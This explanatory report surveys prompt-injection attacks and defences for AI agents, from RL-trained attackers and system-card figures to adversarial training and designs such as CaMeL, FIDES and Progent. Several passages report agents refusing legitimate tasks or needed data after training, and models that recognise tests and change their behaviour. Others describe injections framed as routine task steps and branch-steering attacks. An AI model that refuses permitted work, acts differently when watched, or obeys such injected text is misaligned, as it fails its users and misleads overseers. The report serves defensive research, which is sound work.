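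Attacks may look more transferable than they are because contestants who found a trick that worked on one model could try it on the next. But the overlap is large. One template, with only small changes of wording, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Hofer and colleagues found a similar barrier with automated attacks. Those that they tuned on two small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. Attacking GPT-5 directly, with a search that could see its replies, succeeded about 5% of the time. (They also report success within four attempts in 30% of cases. Four attempts at 5% could give 20% at most, so the two figures can't describe the same set of attempts.)

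Keeping the assistant's model secret should therefore help against an attacker who practises on a small free model, but it helps much less against one who pays to practise on a strong one.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

A third option is to train a language model to write the attacks, since people are expensive and a search has to start again for each target. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something and becomes more likely to do similar things if it receives a reward. For prompt injection, the attacking model writes a text and receives a reward of 1 if the target agent carries out the injected task and 0 if it does not.

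*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains why this breaks down against strong targets. The paper's training method compares attempts in groups of *K*, and the attacker learns only from groups that contain both a success and a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that a group contains both is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᴷ − *s*ᴷ. With a success rate of 0.1% and ten attempts per group, only about 1% of groups would be useful. With a success rate of zero, the attacker would never improve. Two earlier training methods, aimed directly at OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, ended with exactly 0% success.

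Yin and colleagues got round this by training the attacker on progressively harder targets, first GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6 Luna and finally GPT-5.6 Terra. Before each step, they checked that the attacker already succeeded occasionally against the next target. The attacker trained on the full series had a 45.0% success rate against Terra within ten attempts, compared with 1.6% when Luna was skipped.

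Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, attacked Luna and Terra on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 attack cases in shopping, software and daily life. It succeeded against Luna 69.6% of the time on one attempt and 93.8% within ten. Against Terra, the rates were 18.3% and 45.0%. Each attempt was made without using the results of earlier ones. If the attempts were independent and each had an 18.3% chance of success, at least one in ten would succeed against Terra 87% of the time. The much lower observed rate suggests that Terra resisted nearly all attacks in some scenarios and was easy to fool in others.

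The researchers then tried the same attacker on six models that it had never trained against:

| Target model | Static attack | Trained attacker, one attempt | Trained attacker, within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.0% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0.0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
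| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 3.6% | 49.0% | 87.1% |

A static test would have ranked the first five models equally. The model trained with SecOPD, a training method designed to resist adaptive attacks, did second worst.

The attacker had trained on AgentDyn's software tasks, so its score on the full benchmark is somewhat inflated. Against Terra, its success rate within ten attempts was 58.3% on software tasks, 31.7% on shopping tasks, and 29.9% on AgentDojo, which was not used in training. After one round of further training against Muse Spark 1.2, the attacker's success rate within ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. It also reached 73.9% against the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, without training against it.

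OpenAI has its own attacker, GPT-Red, which it has not released. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's August 2026 tests, indirect attacks succeeded 2.94% of the time against Luna, 3.32% against Terra and 3.77% against Sol, the largest version. Luna looks marginally the safest of the three by these figures, but the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained succeeded almost four times as often against Luna as against Terra on a single attempt. The two results don't contradict each other, because the scenarios and attackers differ, but a ranking of models under one attacker may not hold under another.

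### What the newest models' safety reports measure

Developers publish a safety report, usually called a system card, with each major model. Most system cards now include results for prompt injection, but developers report different things.

Some results are for the model alone, and others are for the product with its safeguards. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's May 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, attacks succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The lower figure is relevant to people who use Anthropic's browser agent. A company that builds its own assistant on the same model may not have those safeguards and should probably plan for a success rate closer to the higher figure.

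The success rate also depends on the kind of work. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's June system card, reports an attack success rate in programming tasks of 2.09% against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against the newer Claude Fable 5. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. If the 0.41% is a share of individual attempts, it could mean that the attacker succeeded every time in 0.41% of scenarios and never in the rest, or that it succeeded once in each of 82% of scenarios. Distinguishing these cases requires a success rate per scenario. Early in 2026, VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only one published success rates for repeated attempts.

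Comparisons between successive models are also limited. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark, which tests different models on the same attacks. But Anthropic based its claim of improvement for Claude Sonnet 5 partly on a new benchmark, so its rates may not be comparable with those in older system cards. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaks come from hostile users, whereas the bill-paying assistant's main problem is hostile mail. Failure rates for direct and indirect attacks can differ widely. In OpenAI's August tests, Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones.

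Tests that plant an obviously out-of-place instruction also leave out the altered tasks and false facts that Gong, Zhang and their colleagues studied. Attacks through an agent's memory are missed if the test ends with the session. None of the rates predicts how often real agents will be successfully attacked, which also depends on how many people try and what they know about the target.

Models may also behave differently outside tests. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released that November. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audits, a judge model concluded that Mythos 5.2 had recognised a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figure was 32–36% for three other recent Claude models. These audits did not specifically test prompt injection,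 and cheema complains that Anthropic does little to estimate how the awareness changes behaviour. If a model is more suspicious of an email when it suspects a test, the measured success rate of prompt injection will be too low.

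## Can training make an agent resist hostile inputs?

Training can make successful attacks much rarer and harder to carry out, but attackers have still found attacks that work. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, which had been trained on fixed attack templates. In adversarial training, developers instead train a model on the strongest attacks they can find against it, and keep looking for new ones as it improves.

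### Training on the worst input

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to make its average error small. Adversarial training makes the error small on the worst version of each example:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ; x′, y) ]

Here x is an input and y is the correct output. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, and E is the average over the training examples. S(x), the allowed set, contains every altered input x′ that the attacker may substitute for x.

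Training alternates between two steps. In the inner search, the developer keeps the parameters fixed and looks for the x′ with the largest loss. In the outer update, the developer changes the parameters to reduce the loss on that x′. The search then starts again, because the updated model has different weak points.

If the inner search always found the true maximum, a low result would guarantee good behaviour on everything in S(x), at least for the training examples. Real searches find only some of the bad inputs, so their result is a lower bound on the worst case. A model can do well in training but fail on an input the search missed.

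For images, S(x) is easy to define. It can contain every picture whose pixels differ from the original's by at most a small amount. Such a change is too slight to turn a cat into a dog, so the correct label stays the same. Pixel values also vary smoothly, so the developer can calculate which changes increase the loss.

Language has neither advantage. Changing one digit of an account number sends the money somewhere else, but adding a paragraph of injected instructions should not affect what the agent does. If S(x) contained every email that a fraudster might write, it would also contain genuine emails that need a different response. The search is also slower because the developer has to try one wording after another.

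### What happened with images and Go

Researchers described these attacks on image classifiers in 2013, and defences improved modestly over the next decade. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, cites DensePure, a leading defence of 2022 that cleans up a picture before classifying it. For very small changes to the pixels, DensePure guaranteed the correct label on 77.8% of test images. Tripling the permitted change, which was still too small for people to see, reduced that to 54.6%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 84%, which ordinary classifiers had reached four years earlier.

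In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. Robustness had looked easier to achieve in Go because programs play it far better than people do, an attacker can only make legal moves, and winning requires resisting an opponent.

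The first version of the adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. After Wang and colleagues blocked that trick, a second version learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then losing it. This version won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, more than enough to beat any human, and 72% when KataGo used ten million. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

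In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to the program's training, and the hardened program never lost to the original adversary. After further training against the hardened program, that adversary won 92% of games. A new adversary still won 56% of games against a later version of KataGo, from May 2024, at 65,536 search steps.

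Researchers then ran nine rounds of adversarial training on the Go program KataGo, with a new adversary in each. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one won 42% of games against it even when the program used 65,536 search steps per move. Another adversary, trained separately with under 5% of the program's computing power, won 81% of games when the program used 512 steps but only 4% when it used 4,096. So the training made the program harder to exploit when it had time to search. An adversary also won 78% of games against a program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's type of neural network.

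Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training against them, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection might eventually make the system robust. KataGo's developer, in a comment on the article *Beyond the Board*, explains why that collection might have to be enormous. Ring positions come in a combinatorially large number of varieties, and once an adversary finds one that works, its training does little to push it towards others. The conference version of Tseng and colleagues' paper, published in April 2025, still reports that no defence withstood adaptive attacks.

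### Teaching a model which text to obey

Developers can train a language agent to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives instructions from its makers and user priority over any in a web page or email. Software labels the outside text so that the model can distinguish it from those instructions. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that these hierarchies reduce but do not eliminate the risk of prompt injection, and that most tests of them used models on their own instead of working agents.

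Preference training uses examples of good and bad responses to make a model more likely to give the good ones than the bad ones. To train Meta-SecAlign this way, its developers took ordinary requests with accompanying data and inserted an unrelated instruction into the data. The good response was the original model's answer to the clean input, and the bad response was its answer to the inserted instruction.

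Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, identify two weaknesses in this method. Its training attacks are too easy, and its loss holds the model close to an insecure reference. To see why, let R(p, x) be how strongly a model p prefers the good response on input x:

R(p, x) = log p(good | x) − log p(bad | x)

Write p for the model in training and p₀ for the original, undefended model. Both methods use a loss of this form:

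loss = −log σ( β [ R(p, injected input) − R(p₀, reference input) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model must stay to the reference. Meta-SecAlign's loss, known as DPO, uses the injected input as the reference input, while SecPO's loss uses the clean one.

Suppose the original model's preference R is −20 on the injected input, where it leans towards obeying the attacker, and +100 on the clean input. Training has brought the new model to +20 on the injected input. With β at 0.1, as in SecPO, the DPO loss is about 0.02, because +20 is already far better than −20. Training on this example nearly stops. The SecPO loss is about 8, because +20 is still far below +100, so training continues at almost full strength. (The numbers are invented.)

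Chen and colleagues derive the change from an imaginary ideal model. On clean input, it would behave exactly like the original model. On injected input, it would behave as if the injection were absent. Nobody has such a model, but its response to an injected training example must match the original model's response to the clean version, which the developer already has:

p_ideal(response | injected input) = p₀(response | clean input)

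This works only in training, where the developer inserted the attack and can remove it to get a clean copy of the input. An agent reading real mail doesn't have that copy.

### How much SecPO helps

To produce harder training attacks, Chen and colleagues searched for injections that worked against Llama-3.1-8B. For each example, an attacking model proposed eight injections, the current version of Llama responded, and a judge model scored the results. The next round started from the best injection. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, they used the strongest injection to update Llama. In one example, the user asks for a program that finds prime numbers, and the accompanying text includes a claim that a final check requires an anagram of "fire".

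A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, was trained on the attacks that had worked best against Llama, without a new search for attacks. It was then tested on 1,024 simple tasks without tools, using three adaptive attacks not used in training. The highest attack success rate was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for the same model trained with Meta-SecAlign's method.

Those two maxima come from different attacks. A genetic search with up to 800 attempts per task succeeded 13.3% of the time against SecPO and 93.7% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign but only 1.8% of the time against SecPO within ten attempts. The 1.8% may understate SecPO's vulnerability because, as Yin and colleagues showed, an attacker trained directly against a strong target can have too few successes to learn from.

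Harder training attacks account for only part of the improvement. They reduced the genetic search's success rate from 93.7% to 60.9% with the old loss, and the new loss then reduced it further to 13.3%.

The training also carried over to agents, although none of the training examples involved tools. On 80 AgentDojo cases, the genetic search succeeded 8.8% of the time against SecPO and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. SecPO also helped with attacks that resemble the user's own task, like those Gong and colleagues studied. In 481 such cases from another benchmark, a fixed attack succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO and 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign. One of these attacks asked an agent diagnosing a patient for a wrong but plausible diagnosis.

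### Two other defences and their attackers

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) aims for the same ideal behaviour without pairs of good and bad responses. It uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own earlier outputs. A frozen copy of the model invents tasks, solves them and writes injections for them. A second copy then reads either the clean or the injected version of each task, and training moves its next-word probabilities towards those the frozen copy gave on the clean version.

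*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a method called RETA, which trains an agent to reason before each action. The agent points out any text meant to redirect it and checks that its next tool call follows from the user's request, which an attacker cannot change however many times they reword an injection.

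All three papers report results on AgentDojo and compare their method with Meta-SecAlign's:

| | SecPO | RETA | RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-4-12B |
| Attacker in the test | Adaptive, up to 800 attempts per task | Adaptive, knows the defence; average of six attacks | Static, chosen without regard to the model |
| Success with no defence | 81.3% | 32.1% | 39.5% |
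| Success against Meta-SecAlign's method | 78.8% | 12.5% | 1.1% |
| Success against the new method | 8.8% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed without an attack, before and after training | 89.7%, 90.7% | 61.9%, 60.8% | 84.5%, 83.5% |

Meta-SecAlign's method looks nearly useless in one column and nearly perfect in another. The models differ, but much of the gap must come from differences between the attacks. Adaptive attacks defeat this method, yet it did almost as well as RAISED on the same test. RAISED's 1.0% is therefore weak evidence of security against an attacker who adapts.

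RETA was tested against adaptive attacks on only 40 cases per model, which He and colleagues chose because the undefended model was vulnerable to them. Even on these cases, the average attack succeeded against the undefended model less than a third of the time, so the attacks were probably weaker than those used to test SecPO. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate was 3.75% with RETA and 5.00% with Meta-SecAlign, a difference of three successes in 240 trials. SecPO has the strongest evidence of the three, though the attackers in its tests could not use the model's parameters, and Chen and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning.

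### More attacks can make worse training data

Attacks that succeed more often do not necessarily provide better training. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the team behind RETA, compared two attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on only 33.39%. But after the agent was trained by reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the most successful of three unfamiliar attacks worked 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's attacks. Training on PISmith's attacks gave the worse result in three of four such comparisons, though each used only 40 test cases.

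He and colleagues think the stronger attacker had found a few tricks and reused them with different wording. The same thing happened in Go, where an adversary had no incentive to find a second way to win. To fix this, they have another model describe the trick behind each successful attack, and they reward the attacker more when earlier tricks don't explain the attack. Across three models trained this way, adaptive attacks succeeded 0–10% of the time.

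### Are more capable models more robust?

Better understanding should make models more robust if they are fooled because they misunderstand. FAR.AI's 2023 article acknowledges that capability often improves robustness, and that image classifiers are harder to fool if they are first trained on more general data. But the Go results show that capability alone is not enough. In language agents, greater capability could both help and hurt. *CoDeL* (2026), which describes a defence tested only on small models, conjectures that larger models would notice sooner that they were going off course, but might also find a plausible demand more persuasive because they follow instructions better.

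In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5-Nano may have done best partly because it couldn't carry out the attacker's task. The scores don't show whether GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-5 because of greater capability or training against injection. Dziemian and colleagues compared 13 models in their competition and concluded that a model's family and training method mattered more than its capability.

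SecPO allows a closer comparison, because Chen and colleagues trained two models of very different ability with nearly the same method. Before training, the genetic search succeeded every time against both models. After training, it succeeded 12.3% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 13.3% against the 27-billion-parameter Qwen. The larger model may have been at a disadvantage because it was trained on attacks found against the smaller one, but its extra ability gave it no visible protection from this attack.

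A newer version of a model can also be less robust. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested jailbreaks, not prompt injection. The jailbreaks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against its update, Fable 5.1. Fable 5 looked robust partly because it refused so often. It answered only 56.1% of a matched set of hostile prompts, while Fable 5.1 answered 76.4%. Accounting for this difference removed much of the gap between the two under one adaptive attack.

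### What the user loses

Refusing is a poor defence against injection, because the user's request is legitimate and the agent needs outside text to fulfil it. In an example from Dhouib and colleagues, a user tells an agent to change a password and not to ask for further help. A tool then tells the agent to enter a verification code, which the agent can look up. The original model finds the code and finishes the task, while a model trained against injection stops and asks the user for the code. The bill-paying assistant might similarly leave a bill unpaid because the electricity company's email says to include a customer number.

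Training can make a model ignore useful directions in tool results, because it repeatedly penalises the model for following directions there and rarely rewards it for following useful ones. RAISED therefore includes many tasks that can't be finished without following useful directions. On AgentDyn, which has many tasks of this kind, Gemma completed 61.7% of tasks before training, 60.0% after RAISED and 45.6% after Meta-SecAlign's method.

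The loss can be much larger. In the *PIPETTE* experiments, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before adversarial training and 15.5% after it was trained to imitate correct actions during RL-Hammer's attacks. Models trained with RETA kept nearly all of their ability on clean input, but under adaptive attack the Qwen3-4B version completed 55.8% of its users' tasks, compared with 69.2% for Meta-SecAlign. He and colleagues found that RETA-trained models sometimes refused to use data that the task required. In other cases, the models correctly identified an instruction as untrusted in their reasoning but carried it out anyway.

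Commercial models may also refuse too often. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of AgentDyn's 60 tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, a difference of eight tasks. They attribute much of Claude's shortfall to excessive refusals.

### Attacks that nobody has found yet

SecPO reduced the success of attacks that were not used in training, so training can teach an agent to resist more than the attacks it has seen. But all of the test attacks tried to insert an instruction, and each search for a successful attack stopped after a fixed number of attempts. The results therefore don't establish how well a longer search or a new kind of attack would work.

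The attacks that still worked against SecPO mostly presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a software project's instructions told the agent to write and run an unrelated script that used an outdated security method. The agent did so and also completed the repair its user had requested. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks that Chen and colleagues examined on one benchmark, the agent still completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

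Training raised the average cost of a successful attack on AgentDojo from $5.92 to $34.90. That might deter someone who has to find a new attack for every victim, but $35 is little to spend on stealing a large payment.

Chen and colleagues argue that their results weaken the case against ever relying on a model for security, and that sandboxes have failed too. They recommend using both model training and sandboxing, and do not consider prompt injection solved. Their method assumes that the agent can distinguish trusted text from untrusted text, and it does not cover false information that contains no instruction.

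Training on text alone cannot fully teach an assistant to tell genuine messages from forgeries. When an electricity company changes banks, for example, a fraudster can copy its email and alter only the account number. If the assistant has seen neither account number before, it needs outside information to tell which email is genuine, which it could get by calling the company on the phone number from an old bill.

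## Can an agent be designed so that hostile text cannot direct it?

Training makes a model less likely to obey instructions in a stranger's email, but the same model still reads the email and chooses what to do next. Several research groups have split those two jobs between two models. One decides which tools to use and never sees text from outsiders, while the other reads that text but has no tools. Hostile text can't add an action to the agent's plan, although it can still affect the details of planned actions.

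### A planner that never reads the mail

The simplest version is the dual-model pattern, which Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and has access to the tools. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages, and is treated as if it could be following an attacker's instructions at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between the two.

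Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it, and the controller stores the text under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model receives only the name and sends a command to summarize VAR1. The controller then gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model sends a command to show VAR2 to the user. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the model that can send mail or move money.

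The privileged model must not receive anything the quarantined model writes, except when the quarantined model chooses its answer from a fixed list, such as "bill", "invitation" or "other". The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it on.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It is awkward to build, one leak of outside text into the privileged model defeats it, and a hostile summary can still trick the user into pasting private data into a stranger's website. It also protects only the agent's control flow (which actions it takes and in what order), leaving the data flow (which values go into those actions) exposed. If the user asks the assistant to send some notes to the address in an email, the attacker can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the privileged model will send the notes there even though that address never appears in its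 input.

### How a CaMeL-style system pays a bill

Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025 to close that gap. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. The planner, which sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, writes a complete program in a restricted form of the language Python. For "Pay this month's electricity bill", the program might look like this:

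```
bill    = latest_email(sender = "electricity company")
amount  = ask_reader("How much is due?", bill, answer_type = number)
account = saved_payee("electricity company")
pay(account, amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line and calls the tools. At the second line, it gives the email to the quarantined reader, which must answer with a number. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements, the interpreter does not forward them, because no line of the program tells it to.

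The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their tags. In the example, the tags would be roughly these:

| Value | Source | What a hostile email can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| bill | Whoever sent the email | Determine all of it |
| amount | The email, by way of the reader | Set it to any number |
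| account | The user's own list of payees | Nothing |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or blocks the call. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example rules forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. The account here would pass, but the amount would not, so the rule would block a legitimate $84 bill along with a fraudulent one. The user could loosen the rule to accept an emailed amount within 20% of last month's, but a fraudulent bill for $94 would then go through.

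Suppose the planner wrote a program that takes the account number from the email, perhaps because the user mentioned that the company had changed banks. The fraudster's number would carry a tag naming the email as its source, and the policy could refuse it however convincing the email's wording was. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar case in which a program takes a recipient's address from an email. An injected instruction can't change the message's subject or body, but the address keeps its untrusted tag until the policy check, and the protection depends on how that check handles the tagged address.

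The tags that record who may read each piece of data protect against theft. If only the user may read a bank statement, a summary of it inherits that restriction, and the policy can stop the program from emailing the summary to anyone else. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that allows email, where an attacker can still send out private data in a plausible message.

A policy that checks one call at a time can't require the assistant to pay or report every bill before finishing. It may also block a program at the last step, after the earlier steps have taken effect. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole program before it runs, by turning it into a map of possible states and searching for a path that breaks a rule. If they find one, they return it to the planner as feedback, and the planner tries again. The check treats loops cautiously, so it may reject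 some safe programs.

### What a hostile message can still change

A policy stops a false value only if it forbids that value's source. When the task requires a number, a date or a summary from the email, the sender controls that content. The altered tasks and false facts that Zhang and colleagues tested exploit this control. An attacker can also spoil the result, for instance by telling the reader to return an empty summary.

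An attacker can also exploit branches in the program. The planner might write that the assistant should pay at once if the email is a final reminder and otherwise wait until the due date. Whoever writes the email then chooses which branch runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. It adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planner has to prepare branches for whatever might appear. A fake button can send such an agent down a branch meant for a different situation, so that it takes the wrong action even though that action is in the approved program.

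*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence, COBRA, that constrains the branches themselves. One of its tests is whether a branch's permission expires when the program moves to another branch.

The interpreter can also get the tags wrong. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to false, then changes it to true if the email is a final reminder. If the email is an ordinary bill, "urgent" stays false and keeps its trusted tag, even though the email determined its value. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind. Better software could track them, but until it does, a policy that trusts the tag can make the wrong decision.

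### Tasks that do not fit a fixed plan

Some tasks need the same steps whatever the agent reads. For "Send my three latest emails to my colleague", the planner can refer to the emails by name. The steps for "Read my mail and deal with anything urgent" depend on what the emails say. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call this second kind of task data-dependent in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. They sorted the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo and found that 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the tasks in the chat service Slack were data-dependent, about 20 tasks in all. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, as a person does when paying a bill.

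Programming is harder still, because each error message or failed test affects what the programmer does next. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, point out that a programming agent can't ignore this feedback and still do its job. They placed identical hostile text in three parts of a software project. An agent running on GPT-5.4-mini obeyed the text 8.9% of the time when it was in an existing debugging file, 35.6% when it was in a log, and 93.3% when it came back as a response to the agent's own action. The attack therefore worked best in the feedback that a planner would most need to see.

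A partial solution is to give the planner very little information. In FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, the planner can query the quarantined reader about whether an email requests a meeting and allow only "yes" or "no" as an answer. If the answer is yes, the planner adds a step that creates a calendar entry, while the time and the guests' names stay hidden in a variable. One bit is too little to carry an instruction. A choice among eight prepared tasks carries only three bits, but it lets a stranger's email start any of the eight, so the list is safe only if the user would not mind a stranger starting any task on it.

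### Labels, permissions and compartments

FIDES, Progent and IsolateGPT divide the work differently from CaMeL:

| Design | What it restricts | What has to be right | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Actions outside a program written in advance, and values from forbidden sources | The interpreter, tags and policies | False values from permitted sources, and the choice of branch |
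| FIDES | What the planner may do after reading untrusted text | The labels and policies | False values in hidden variables |
| Progent | Which tools the agent may call, and with what inputs | The list of permissions | Anything within those permissions |
| IsolateGPT | Contact between add-ons from different makers | The interfaces and the user's confirmations | Hostile text that misleads a single add-on |

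FIDES, from Microsoft, has a planner that works one step at a time, so it doesn't require a complete program in advance. Every piece of data carries one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Once the planner has read something untrusted, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks important actions such as payments. To prevent a single email from blocking these actions, FIDES automatically replaces untrusted fields with variable names before the planner sees the data. The planner can open a variable if it has to, but it can then no longer make payments. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats both CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of Willison's pattern.

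Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and a static attack on AgentDojo. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policies, and none against FIDES with them. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes in the last case, but the researchers rejected these after inspecting them. They had marked as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack uses, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly labeled as trusted. A company that deploys FIDES would have to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

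*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call against a list of permissions. A language model writes the list from the user's request, before the agent reads anything else. For the electricity bill, the list might allow the assistant to read mail from the company and pay the company's saved account up to a certain sum.

The list may have to change as the agent learns more, and an attacker could interfere with those changes. Each time the model proposes a new list, Progent compares it with the old one using a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If the old list already allowed every call on the new one, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. A hostile email may still fool the model into proposing a new permission, but that permission can't take effect without approval.

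Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In that test, the software approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore depends on how well the model that wrote the permissions resisted the attacks, and is little evidence of how well the approval step works. When a person reviewed the permissions, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of the permission updates were expansions, so users would review them much less often than they face the constant, tiring requests of other agents.

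Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Zhang and colleagues' refund benchmark uses these attacks, and Progent barely helped against them. A better list of permissions could still catch some of them, for example by fixing the amount as well as the payee if the user's request states the amount.

When permissions are strictly enforced, the weak point is how the list of permissions is written. Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, enforce permissions while the model is composing a tool call, by steering it away from forbidden names and addresses. No adaptive attack succeeded when the permissions were correct. They also tested permissions chosen by a language model, because in practice someone or something has to choose them. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*,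 reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumed an honest policy author and did not address mistakes in the policy.

An assistant might have add-ons from different companies, such as one for travel and another for banking, and in an ordinary agent they would share the same text. IsolateGPT runs them separately, somewhat as a phone separates its apps, and lets them communicate only through defined interfaces with permissions. According to Shi and colleagues, it also asks the user to confirm potentially dangerous operations, such as messages between apps. Rashidi reports that it added less than 30% to the running time or other resource use of most test queries. A malicious travel add-on couldn't read the bank details directly, but the separation wouldn't help the mail add-on recognise a false bill.

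### Marking text compared with withholding secrets

Rashidi also found that researchers almost never test isolation and permission designs against each other on the same benchmark. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, August 2026) does compare several kinds of defence in a small experiment. Rahman and Kim gave an agent a secret code and asked it to summarise a web page that an attacker controlled. The agent could send data to web addresses, but its instructions allowed it to send the code to only one of them.

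When the page openly asked for the code, GPT-4o never leaked it in 200 trials. When the page presented the same leak as a routine technical step, GPT-4o leaked the code 40% of the time, and every time with the two most effective wordings. Rahman and Kim call this difference the framing gap. They then tried the reworded attacks on a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, with different defences:

| Defence | Share of attacks that leaked the code |
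|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Putting the page in a separate input channel | 38.8% |
| A separate channel and a model trained with SecAlign to distrust it | 32.5% |
| A list of permitted destinations | 0% |
| A planner that never sees the page and a reader that never has the code | 0% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and two runs of the same GPT-4o test differed by eight percentage points, so the order of the first three defences means little. SecAlign, a forerunner of Meta-SecAlign, worked as intended against a standard injection, stopping it in all 20 trials, while the model without SecAlign training followed it every time. But SecAlign did not protect the code from an instruction that looked like part of the task.

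The planner and reader's score of zero leaks follows almost directly from the design, because the reader doesn't have the code and so can't leak it. The paper reports no leaks in 100 trials with openly worded attacks, but elsewhere mentions one slip by the planner in 100. The test was also easy for this defence, because the agent took only one step and the right step didn't depend on anything on the page. Nine of ten summaries of harmless pages were satisfactory. The experiment used only the split between planner and reader, without CaMeL's tags or interpreter, and newer training methods such as SecPO might do better than SecAlign did. Even so, the experiment suggests that labelling text as untrusted gives less protection than keeping secrets away from the model that reads it.

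### When one agent instructs another

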